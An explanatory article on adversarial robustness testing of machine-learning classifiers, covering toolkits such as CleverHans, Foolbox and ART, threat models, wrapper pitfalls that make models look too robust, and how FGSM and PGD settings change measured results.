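# Adversarial robustness testing toolkits and how their results depend on architecture and settings

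## What an adversarial robustness test can show

An adversarial robustness test searches for small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers usually run it with a software library such as CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The library supplies attacks, which are algorithms that search for these changes, and the user runs them on a model. The result is the percentage of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks have run.

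*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look identical to a person. One has a small, precisely computed change, and an image-recognition network classifies it as a yield sign.

### The model and its gradients

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its designer first picks an architecture, which is a family of functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Training then sets the weights so that the model makes few errors on a large collection of labelled examples. Training normally starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights.

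A toy classifier for two-pixel images is enough to show most of what follows. The pixels, x₁ and x₂, each range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The architecture is a weighted sum, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the model assigns the image to class 1 when s is positive. Model A has weights (2, −1) and model B has weights (−1, 2), both with b = −0.3. The image (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class 1, and both models classify it correctly, with s = 0.2.

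The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each pixel. For model A it is (2, −1), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second lowers the score fastest. Changing each by 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.6), where model A's score is −0.1 and its answer is wrong. The same change raises model B's score to 0.5, further from an error. To fool B with changes of that size, an attacker has to move both pixels the other way, to (0.6, 0.4). In a deep network the gradient differs from input to input and takes more work to compute, but attacks use it in much the same way.

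### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small perturbation budget ε, an altered input x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Some papers also require that the model classified x correctly. The definition assumes that an alteration within the budget does not change the true class, which is plausible for faint noise on a photograph but less so as ε grows.

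For images, D is nearly always a norm of the change δ = x′ − x. Four norms are in common use, and they disagree about which changes are small. Here they are for two changes to the two-pixel image:

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4) | δ = (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| L2 | straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂²) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
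| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The changes (0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0.5) are the same size in L2. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.45 can make only the first, and an attacker with an L1 budget of 0.6 can make only the second. So "robust at ε = 0.3" means very little without the norm and the pixel scale. For example, an ε of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 8 steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files.

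The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, the stated limits on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong output (a targeted attack). Capabilities cover what the attacker may change and by how much. A norm is not always the right limit, since someone disguising malware can change as much of the program as they like if it remains harmful. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can, at most, see the model's outputs for chosen inputs.

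Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits match real attackers poorly. They still defend these limits because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The reverse does not follow, and passing a norm-bounded test is no evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who rotates the image.

### Testing and verification

Goodfellow and Papernot, two of the creators of CleverHans, distinguish testing from verification in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017). Testing means running the system under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification means producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. A test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n inputs fail, but a security guarantee requires showing that at most n fail.

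If a model still classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly after an attack, its measured robust accuracy is 70%. Its true robust accuracy counts only the images it classifies correctly under every allowed change. That figure is at most 70%, and the test cannot rule out zero. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains that when one attack fails on an input, a different attack might still succeed.

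In the toy model, a poor attack might brighten both pixels by 0.1. Model A's score rises to 0.3, the answer stays right, and the test records a pass, although (0.4, 0.6) is an adversarial example within the same L∞ budget. Verification is easy for a model this simple. If no pixel may move by more than ε, model A's score can fall by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.05 the score cannot drop below 0.05, so there is no adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.05 from (0.5, 0.5). The same calculation is very hard for a deep network, and programs that attempt it are known as verifiers.

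Attacks prove little, but they are still useful, mainly because random trials do worse. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of triggering a failure. An attack searches for failures, so if it finds none, that is better evidence of robustness than a clean run of random inputs. How much better depends on how good the attack was.

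Even a proof of robustness has limits. The verifiers that Goodfellow and Papernot considered proved only that a model's answer stays constant in some neighbourhood of a specific input. Nobody can list every input the model will meet, so most of the neighbourhoods that matter go unchecked. The choice of neighbourhood is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small norm balls because people agree that everything inside has the same class, but the full region where the true class is constant is presumably larger and oddly shaped. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot add that a defender can prove that an L∞ ball contains no adversarial examples and still face an attacker whose change is large in that norm but does not alter the true class.

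### Why CleverHans exists

CleverHans began in October 2016 as a joint project of OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was taking cues from the people around it. The project's documentation uses the horse as a metaphor for models that score well on familiar data without having learned the underlying task.

Robustness results are hard to compare when each laboratory writes its own attack code. If one laboratory reports 90% accuracy under attack and another reports 60%, the first model may be more robust, or the first laboratory's attack may be weak. *cleverhans v0.1* (Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) offered reference implementations so that everyone could run the same code. Using the same code and settings on both models removes that source of doubt.

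They went further, promising that researchers who used the library could "be assured" that high accuracy on a benchmark meant a robust model. Version 0.1 contained a single attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. Goodfellow and Papernot repeated the promise more strongly in 2017, writing that if a defence obtains high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, the test "conclusively shows that the defense is strong".

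This does not follow, because high accuracy against a reference attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found few failures. A few paragraphs earlier, they themselves warn that a model that withstands FGSM may still fall to attacks that use more computation. To conclude that the defence is strong, one also needs to know that no other attack within the threat model would do better, and they say that testing cannot give this upper bound. A shared implementation protects against bugs but not against a bad choice of attack. For example, model A would still get full marks against a flawless, standardised version of "brighten both pixels".

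By July 2018 the wording had changed. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot wrote that high accuracy would show that the defence "overcomes this standard implementation of the attack", a claim the evidence can support. They also wrote that such testing is no substitute for verification.

Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) is a defence that replaces each incoming image with the closest match a generative model can produce, then classifies the replacement. Its implementation was built partly on CleverHans. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the paper reported 98.9% accuracy for one classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack, among the strongest white-box attacks then known. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack designed for Defense-GAN that succeeded on 45% of inputs. The two experiments used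 different distance limits, so their figures are not directly comparable, but few people would call a defence strong when an attack succeeds that often.

Defense-GAN was not an exception. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to standard attacks (a form of gradient masking). They circumvented six of these seven completely and the other partially. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, although the original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks, meaning attacks redesigned for the specific defence. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Papernot, wrote in 2019 that running existing attacks with default settings is "not sufficient".

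### What a result depends on

Even a well-chosen attack produces a result for only one trained model. That result can depend on the architecture, the training settings, the final weights and the attack settings. Training settings such as the learning rate affect it only through the final weights, because the attack runs on the function defined by the architecture and those weights. It is still useful to distinguish all four, because a report may give one and omit the others.

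Samangouei and colleagues' comparison experiments suggest how much architecture can affect robustness. They gave four classifier designs the same adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Under a white-box FGSM attack with ε = 0.3, the four classifiers' accuracy on MNIST was 65.1%, 6.0%, 78.6% and 73.2%. The networks also had different weights, so architecture may not account for the whole spread.

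Networks that differ only in their weights can get very different robustness results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with the same architecture and settings, changing only the seed. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a verifier on 100 images per network, with an L∞ budget of 0.007. The share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The verifier had only five minutes per image, and an image without a proof may still be robust. Part of the spread may therefore reflect how easy each network was to verify, but one network's result would still have been a poor guide to another's.

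Attack-based scores vary in a similar way. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular form of adversarial training, TRADES, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared two models with identical architecture and training settings but different seeds, using PGD-10, a ten-step gradient attack, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

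| Accuracy | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Testing with PGD-10 alone would have favored the second model, which is about half as robust as the first under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues found that batch size, the number of examples per training step, affected how often training runs were unstable. They counted a run as unstable when accuracy under PGD-10 exceeded accuracy under a black-box attack by at least 8 percentage points, a sign of gradient masking. With the other settings fixed, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven of ten at 256, and none at 512.

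The attack implementations, threat model, procedure for choosing settings and test images can be reused from one model to the next, but the resulting percentage applies only to the model tested. Even a retrained copy of the same model needs a new test. In 2016, Goodfellow and colleagues asked users to report the library version, the attacks and their parameter values, the data preparation and the model family, but not the weights. They also treated any bug fix that altered a benchmark result as a major version change. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to publish the exact trained model they had evaluated, because figures from a different one may not match. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), reports now usually contain two numbers, accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack. Both numbers are specific to the weights tested.

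## How the toolkits connect to a model

An attack has to run the model many times, and most attacks also need its gradients. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main frameworks for building neural networks, each have their own commands for this. A toolkit therefore puts a layer of code, called a wrapper, between the attack and the model to run the right commands for the framework. A mistake in the wrapper can invalidate a test even when the attack is correct.

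### One test from start to finish

A complete test fits in about 70 lines of code. Foolbox's *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* attacks ResNet-18, a standard classifier for photographs, in six steps:

1. Load the trained weights and switch the model to evaluation mode, which turns off behaviour meant only for training.
2. Wrap the model. The user declares that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and gives the mean and standard deviation for normalising each colour channel.
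3. Load 16 labelled images and measure ordinary accuracy through the wrapper.
4. Run PGD (projected gradient descent) at 13 L∞ budgets from 0 to 1.
5. For each budget, report robust accuracy as one minus the share of successful attacks.
6. Put the attacked images back through the model, recompute the accuracy and print the size of every change.

Each of the 16 images accounts for 6.25 percentage points of accuracy, so this example is too coarse to measure robustness and serves only as a demonstration. Accuracy well above zero at the largest budget, ε = 1, would still point to a broken test, because the attacker may replace the image with any other image.

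The attack returns two copies of each altered image, one raw and one clipped to the budget. Step 6 uses the clipped copies because a raw copy might exceed the budget and would need a separate check.

### What each wrapper asks for

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by what they need from the model. Gradient-based attacks need its gradients, score-based attacks need only the logits or probabilities, and decision-based attacks need only the chosen class.

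The three toolkits divide the work between user and wrapper differently:

| | CleverHans 2.1.0 | Foolbox | ART 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | TensorFlow, with a ready-made wrapper for Keras | PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX (since version 3) | nine libraries, including three for boosted decision trees |
| Valid input range | an optional setting of the attack | declared in the wrapper | declared in the wrapper |
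| Normalisation | left to the user | given to the wrapper | given to the wrapper |
| If there are no gradients | an attack that estimates them | score-based and decision-based attacks | black-box attacks on any Python function that returns predictions |

CleverHans requires the least from a model. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes the library's model class as "very lightweight" and makes users responsible for preparing the data. This keeps the library simple, but it leaves no record in the library of how the user prepared the images. Version 4.0.0, the latest, has separate attack code for JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2.

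The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, builds its model wrapper in layers. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a base layer that provides predictions, which is enough for black-box attacks. White-box attacks require a second layer, with one function for the gradient of the loss (the error measure used in training) and another for the gradients of the class scores. Neural networks have a further layer that can switch between training and prediction, and decision trees have one that returns the trees.

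ART's wrapper can also include a defence that cleans up each input before the model receives it. ART then computes gradients back through the defence, or approximates them if the defence has none, so that the attack is built against the model and its defence together.

Rauber and colleagues included a wrapper in Foolbox that takes predictions from one model and gradients from another, so that gradient attacks can run on a model without gradients. Foolbox later added wrappers that estimate gradients or average a random model over several runs. Version 3 was a complete rewrite, so scripts written for version 2 may need rewriting. Foolbox now documents only four model wrappers, plus one that changes the input range.

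The toolkits also treat labels differently. Foolbox's script passes the true labels to the attack. In ART, an untargeted attack by default pushes the input away from whatever class the model currently predicts. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying true labels there because of label leaking, in which the perturbation itself reveals the correct class. But if the model already misclassifies an image, the default attack pushes it away from the wrong answer and may push it into the right one, so a tester should count such images as failures from the start. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, an older version does not run the attack on such an image and returns it unchanged as an adversarial example at distance zero.

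### How a bad connection changes the answer

The worst connection errors leave ordinary accuracy unchanged but make the model look more robust than it is. One such error is passing probabilities to an attack that expects logits. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so every prediction stays the same. However, the Carlini-Wagner attack works by shrinking the lead of the correct class's logit over the runner-up's. With two classes and a lead of 20, cutting the lead to 10 brings the attack halfway to an error, but the difference between the two probabilities falls only from 1.0000 to 0.9999. An attack working on probabilities therefore has almost no gradient to follow and may stop near the original image. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient are less affected because they ignore its size, but they also fail if the gradient values round to zero.

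There is no universal convention for whether to use logits or probabilities. ART's prediction function returns either, depending on a setting. Nicolae and colleagues note that the well-known Jacobian saliency map attack has circulated in a version that uses logits and one that uses probabilities, and that ART's version uses probabilities.

Input ranges cause a simpler problem. An ε of 0.3 is a large change on a scale from 0 to 1, about 76 of the 255 brightness steps. If the model takes pixels from 0 to 255 and the user leaves ε at 0.3, the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3 of a step, and nearly any model will pass. A range error can also make a model look far more fragile than it is. Foolbox's original version divided distances by the declared range, so a user who declared 0 to 255 for images that ran from 0 to 1 would get L∞ distances 255 times too small.

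The instructions for the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* competition (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) required every entry to accept pixel values from 0 to 255. Entrants whose models expected values from 0 to 1 had to declare the larger range and have the wrapper divide by 255.

Normalisation is harder to get right, because it can go wrong in two ways and only one lowers accuracy. For ResNet-18, each red value must have 0.485 subtracted and then be divided by 0.229. If the user and the wrapper both normalise the images, the model receives wrongly scaled inputs and ordinary accuracy drops, which is easy to notice. The other mistake occurs when the user normalises the images, gives the wrapper no normalisation, and declares the normalised range as the valid one. The model then receives correct inputs and accuracy is normal, but the attack measures its budget in normalised units. An ε of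 0.031 allows a change of only 0.031 × 0.229 ≈ 0.007 in the original red value, which is about two brightness steps instead of the intended eight. The printed perturbation sizes look fine because they are in the same wrong units.

Leaving a model in training mode can also make test results unreliable. Many networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, or batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. With dropout on, the model can give different answers to the same image, so an attack may record a success that disappears on the next run. In training mode, batch normalisation uses averages over the current batch, so the class a model assigns to an image can depend on the other images in the batch. It also updates the model's stored averages on every run, so the test gradually changes the model. The wrapper in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's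 *Source code for perceptron.models.classification.pytorch* issues a warning if the model is in training mode. Foolbox's example script avoids the problem with a single command in its first step.

Foolbox's FAQ has an entry for users whose model correctly classifies an image that the toolkit returned as adversarial. According to the FAQ, the most likely cause is that the user and the toolkit are evaluating the model differently, for example with different preprocessing, though a model with random outputs can have the same effect. The remedy is to compare the wrapper's output with the model's own logits. Users have no strange image to ask about when a connection error makes an attack fail, so support pages probably understate how often these errors make models look too robust.

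Sometimes a bug in the wrapper changes the result. The release notes for Foolbox 2.4.0, as collected by the package-tracking service PyUp, list a fix to the gradients of PyTorch models. The bug affected DeepFool, another gradient attack, when it ran on more than one image at a time. Someone using an earlier version could have chosen every setting correctly and still got a different result by changing the batch size.

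Measuring accuracy on unmodified images through the wrapper can reveal double normalisation and swapped colour channels, but not an ε in the wrong units or probabilities in place of logits. To find the other two errors, a tester has to inspect the raw outputs, convert the perturbations back to ordinary pixel values, and run the original model on the attacked images without the wrapper.

### Decision trees, tables and policies

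All of these toolkits were originally developed for images, and some of their assumptions fail elsewhere. A decision tree, for example, classifies an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether a connection sent more than 500 bytes. Crossing 500 bytes can change the output, but moving from 300 to 301 has no effect. Because the output is flat between thresholds, it has no useful gradient.

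In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used their tool, AURORA, to test a model built with CatBoost, a library that combines many decision trees. The model sorts network traffic into normal connections and several kinds of intrusion with 99.74% accuracy. The researchers had to drop the Carlini-Wagner attack because CatBoost supplies no gradients. ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and comparing the outputs, found no adversarial examples in 1,000 rows, probably because the model's output doesn't change between the trees' thresholds.

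Two decision-based attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, did find failures, but some relied on rows that no real connection could produce. The table stores a connection's state in a group of columns, one for each possible state. Exactly one of these columns should hold a 1 and the rest 0, but attacks designed for images don't enforce this rule. HopSkipJump changed the model's answer on 81.8% of rows, partly by writing values as high as 247,739 into these columns.

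AURORA handles invalid rows in two ways. It can repair each row after the attack by rounding whole-number columns and keeping only one category active, which lowered HopSkipJump's success rate from 81.8% to 42.9%. It can also discount rows that are invalid or too far from the original, which lowered the rate to 0.12% without any repair. A2PM, a method that lets the user specify which columns are categories and how far the numbers may move, changed the answer on 89.2% of rows and needed no discount.

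So the model is fragile, and the poorly fitted attacks had hidden it. AURORA also combines its measures into a score from 0 to 100:

| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attack for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired attacks and A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| Original image-style attacks | 83 | 73 |

Silva and colleagues use the bottom row to show how a user can misjudge a model by testing it with the wrong methods. The score of 65 is also questionable, because it is an average that includes ZOO, and adding an attack that never works raises the score. Even a valid data row may be impossible for an intruder to produce. AURORA checks that a connection has exactly one protocol, but not whether an attack could still work over that protocol. Silva and colleagues leave cross-column rules to future work.

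ART's wrapper for tree models gives an attack direct access to the trees' thresholds, so the attack doesn't have to estimate a gradient, which trees lack. Nicolae and colleagues list both an attack and a verification method designed for trees.

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses a series of actions, such as firing a spacecraft's engines, and receives rewards along the way. This changes the test more deeply, because there is no correct label for each input and one bad action may not matter. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) wraps a policy as a function that takes an observation and returns an action. Gradient attacks need a second interface that provides a loss for the attack to increase. At every time step the attack alters the observation within its budget, an optional defence processes the result, and the policy acts on it. The score is the total reward over an episode,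 averaged over many episodes and compared with the reward without an attack.

They tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence at five budgets, with three seeds and 40 episodes for each seed and budget. A normalised score of 1 means the attack did no damage overall. In LunarLander, a landing simulation, an agent trained with the SAC algorithm scored 0.590 under PGD, and one trained with DQN scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD.

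Surprisingly, the one-step FGSM did more damage to DQN than the multi-step PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to change the agent's decision. The settings may also matter, because RoAd-RL's default PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each and reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step.

A third LunarLander agent, trained with PPO, scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, as if the attacks had helped it. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the agent was weak to begin with and small disturbances sometimes improved its landings. They say less about a stranger result in highway driving, where the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks with every defence, including defences that badly disrupted the SAC agent on the same task. That would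 happen if the policy chose the same action whatever it observed, or if the altered observations never reached it. Testers should check the connection between the toolkit and this agent before calling the agent robust.

RoAd-RL's interface also gives the attack the policy but not the defence, so the attack, unlike one in ART, computes its gradient as if the defence were absent. Averaging recent observations raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but only against an attack that did not account for the averaging.

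### Which toolkits developers still maintain

A wrapper depends on other people's software, and framework commands change every few years. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined how many toolkits keep up with these changes. They took 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub with 43 terms and screened 334 more candidates by hand. After rejecting tutorials, loose collections of scripts and code that only reproduced one paper, they added 17 tools, for a total of 28. The search covered only Python projects and took at most ten results per query, so it may have missed obscure tools.

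The paper counts a repository as active if its main branch received a commit, or recorded code change, in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart were active. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of one, PromptBench, had archived it. Excluding PromptBench, the estimated median time from first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months. In one place, the paper instead gives a median of 34.7 months. That is almost exactly 180 days shorter, so it is probably the time to the last commit.

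CleverHans had about 6,400 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), more than any other tool in the study, but its last commit was in 2023. Its introductory page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a service that monitors open-source projects, still describes the library as under continual development. The page also lists the versions the developers test with, Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, which are both years old. Foolbox is inactive too. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded no commits to it in the past year, and its latest release, 3.3.4, was more than two years old.

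Owotogbe and colleagues repeatedly point out that inactive toolkits can still be usable. Six of the 22 inactive repositories had commits in 2025, but not recently enough to count as active. AutoAttack is also inactive, though a fixed set of attacks may not need many changes. The formula for FGSM will not go out of date, but the code that connects a toolkit to a framework will, so anyone using an old toolkit with a new framework should first reproduce a published result on a published model.

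### What a rerun needs

The CleverHans project has asked users since 2016 to report the version, attack and settings they used. Under its rules, anyone comparing results with an earlier paper should also use the same version as that paper. The example in the 2.1.0 report gives an ε of 0.3 without a norm, and the current instructions add that this is a max-norm (L∞) limit.

Foolbox's original list also includes the set of test inputs, the distance measure and the criterion for success, since targeted and untargeted attacks give different results. Settings need to be listed only if they differ from the defaults, which is enough as long as the version is recorded, because defaults can change. In CleverHans, results from versions with the same major number, such as 2.0 and 2.1, are comparable, but in Foolbox a minor-version change may alter benchmark results.

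Owotogbe and colleagues would add the exact commit, the date of the run, the versions of the framework and other dependencies, and ideally a saved copy of the whole software environment. Even this describes the toolkit better than the connection. To repeat a test, another researcher also needs:

- the trained weights
- the exact images, the declared input range and the place where normalisation happens
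- whether the model was in evaluation mode and returned logits or probabilities
- the batch size, and the seeds for any random starting points
- for tables, the rules for a valid row; for policies, the version of the simulation and the number of episodes

Setting a random seed does not always make an attack's results repeatable. Some graphics-card routines add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of a gradient, and over many steps these differences can lead to a different image. RoAd-RL computes each episode's seed from a fixed formula, which makes the simulation repeatable but does not remove this source of variation.

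Publishing the attacked inputs also helps, because anyone with the weights can then confirm the failures without running the attack. The inputs should be stored as full-precision numbers, since Papernot and colleagues note that some perturbations are too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to represent. Five of the perturbation budgets in Foolbox's example script are smaller than half an 8-bit brightness step, so saving images attacked within those budgets as 8-bit files would round the perturbations to zero.

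## The attack algorithms and their settings

Once the wrapper works, the tester has to choose an attack and its settings. Five well-known attacks differ in what they need from the model:

| Attack | What it needs from the model | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | one gradient of the loss | budget, loss function |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | a gradient at every step | budget, loss function, step size, number of steps, random starts |
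| Carlini-Wagner (L2 version) | gradients of the logits, often thousands per image | confidence, learning rate, number of steps, search for a constant c |
| Square Attack | a score for each class | budget, number of queries, initial square size |
| Boundary Attack | only the chosen class | starting image, number of queries, step sizes |

A query is one run of the model on one input.

### The fast gradient sign method

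FGSM takes a single step. For an image x with true class y, it computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A final clip keeps the pixels in their valid range.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that, for a linear classifier, FGSM does as much damage as any change within the same L∞ budget can. Take model C, a two-pixel classifier with score s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The image (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class 1 and has a score, or margin, of 0.5. As with model A, the worst change within a budget of ε lowers the score by 3ε, here by darkening both pixels. The smallest L∞ change that reaches the decision boundary is therefore 0.5/3, or about 0.167.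 At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.2, so no attack can succeed. At ε = 0.2, FGSM produces (0.3, 0.3), which scores −0.1, so the model misclassifies it.

The margin of a linear model falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and weights that average 0.01 in absolute value, an ε of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.78. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate to 99%.

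A small change to an attack's formula can change the test result. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the fast gradient value method, a variant of FGSM that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. Suppose a tester scales that gradient so that the largest pixel change equals ε. On model C at ε = 0.18, the second pixel then moves by only 0.09 and the score stays positive, at 0.05, so the model passes. FGSM at the same ε lowers the score to −0.04, and the model fails.

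Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are also close to linear, which would explain why one step so often works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this: the networks it examines are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The gradient at the original image therefore poorly predicts how the network behaves at the edge of a large perturbation budget, and a single step can miss adversarial examples closer to the original image.

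### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. PGD is called a descent method because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points inside the budget. CleverHans lists the version without a random start separately, as the basic iterative method.

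A one-pixel classifier is enough to show how the step size can decide the result. Its score is |x − 0.3| − 0.05, so it is wrong only for values between 0.25 and 0.35. The original image is x = 0.5 and the budget is ε = 0.4:

- FGSM jumps to 0.1, right over the region of errors, and the model passes.
- PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches 0.3 in two steps, and the model fails.
- PGD with ten steps of 0.01 gets only as far as 0.4, and the model passes.
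- PGD with steps of 0.4 bounces between 0.1 and 0.5 forever, and the model passes.

In a real test, it is easy to make the steps too small. A common budget for colour photographs is ε = 8/255, about 0.031. Ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.01, less than a third of what the threat model allows. A 32 by 32 image in three colours has 3,072 values, so the attack can reach only about 0.32^3072 of the allowed region, which is practically zero. The failures also tend to be in the part it can't reach. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observe in *Square Attack* that successful L∞ attacks usually change almost every pixel by the full ε.

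Model C would also pass a test like this. At ε = 0.2, ten steps of 0.01 lower its score only to 0.2, although a single-step FGSM attack with the same ε succeeds.

A tester can catch this mistake by multiplying the step size by the number of steps and comparing the product with ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a total of 0.4 for a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of 2 brightness levels, a total of 14 for a budget of 8. Seven steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget but leave little room for changes of direction. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

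With plenty of steps, the best step size still depends on the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked dozens of published models with 100 steps and five random starts, changing only the step size. These are four of their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| How the model was trained | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
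|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper version | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 55.0% |
| Restricting the network's hidden space | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% |

A step of 2ε can cross the whole allowed region. It does worse than the smaller steps on most models but better on the last two. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that gradient steps work poorly, and that PGD with huge steps does better because it behaves like an informed random search.

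### Restarts and convergence

A gradient search climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may be too low to change the model's answer. Each new random start gives the search another chance, and the image counts as a failure if any of the runs succeeds. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this matters on their adversarially trained MNIST network, which had 98.8% accuracy without an attack and 95.6% under FGSM:

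| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The most thorough version uses 2,000 gradients per image, 50 times as many as the least thorough, and finds failures on another 3.9% of the images.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. For any one image, the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better solutions, and called PGD a "universal" attack of that kind. The experiment supports this conjecture for the networks and loss function they tested. But a tester would also see similar losses from every start if the gradients were useless everywhere and every search got stuck.

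The usual convergence check is to add steps until accuracy stops falling, but an attack can come close to passing it and still miss adversarial examples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for a network built from simulated oscillators. The network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD was 79.8% with 10 steps, 77.9% with 20, 76.5% with 50 and 76.1% with 100. Although the last doubling lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, adversarial images made for a different network, a ResNet-50, lowered it to 70.6%. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts had therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 5.5% of the test images.

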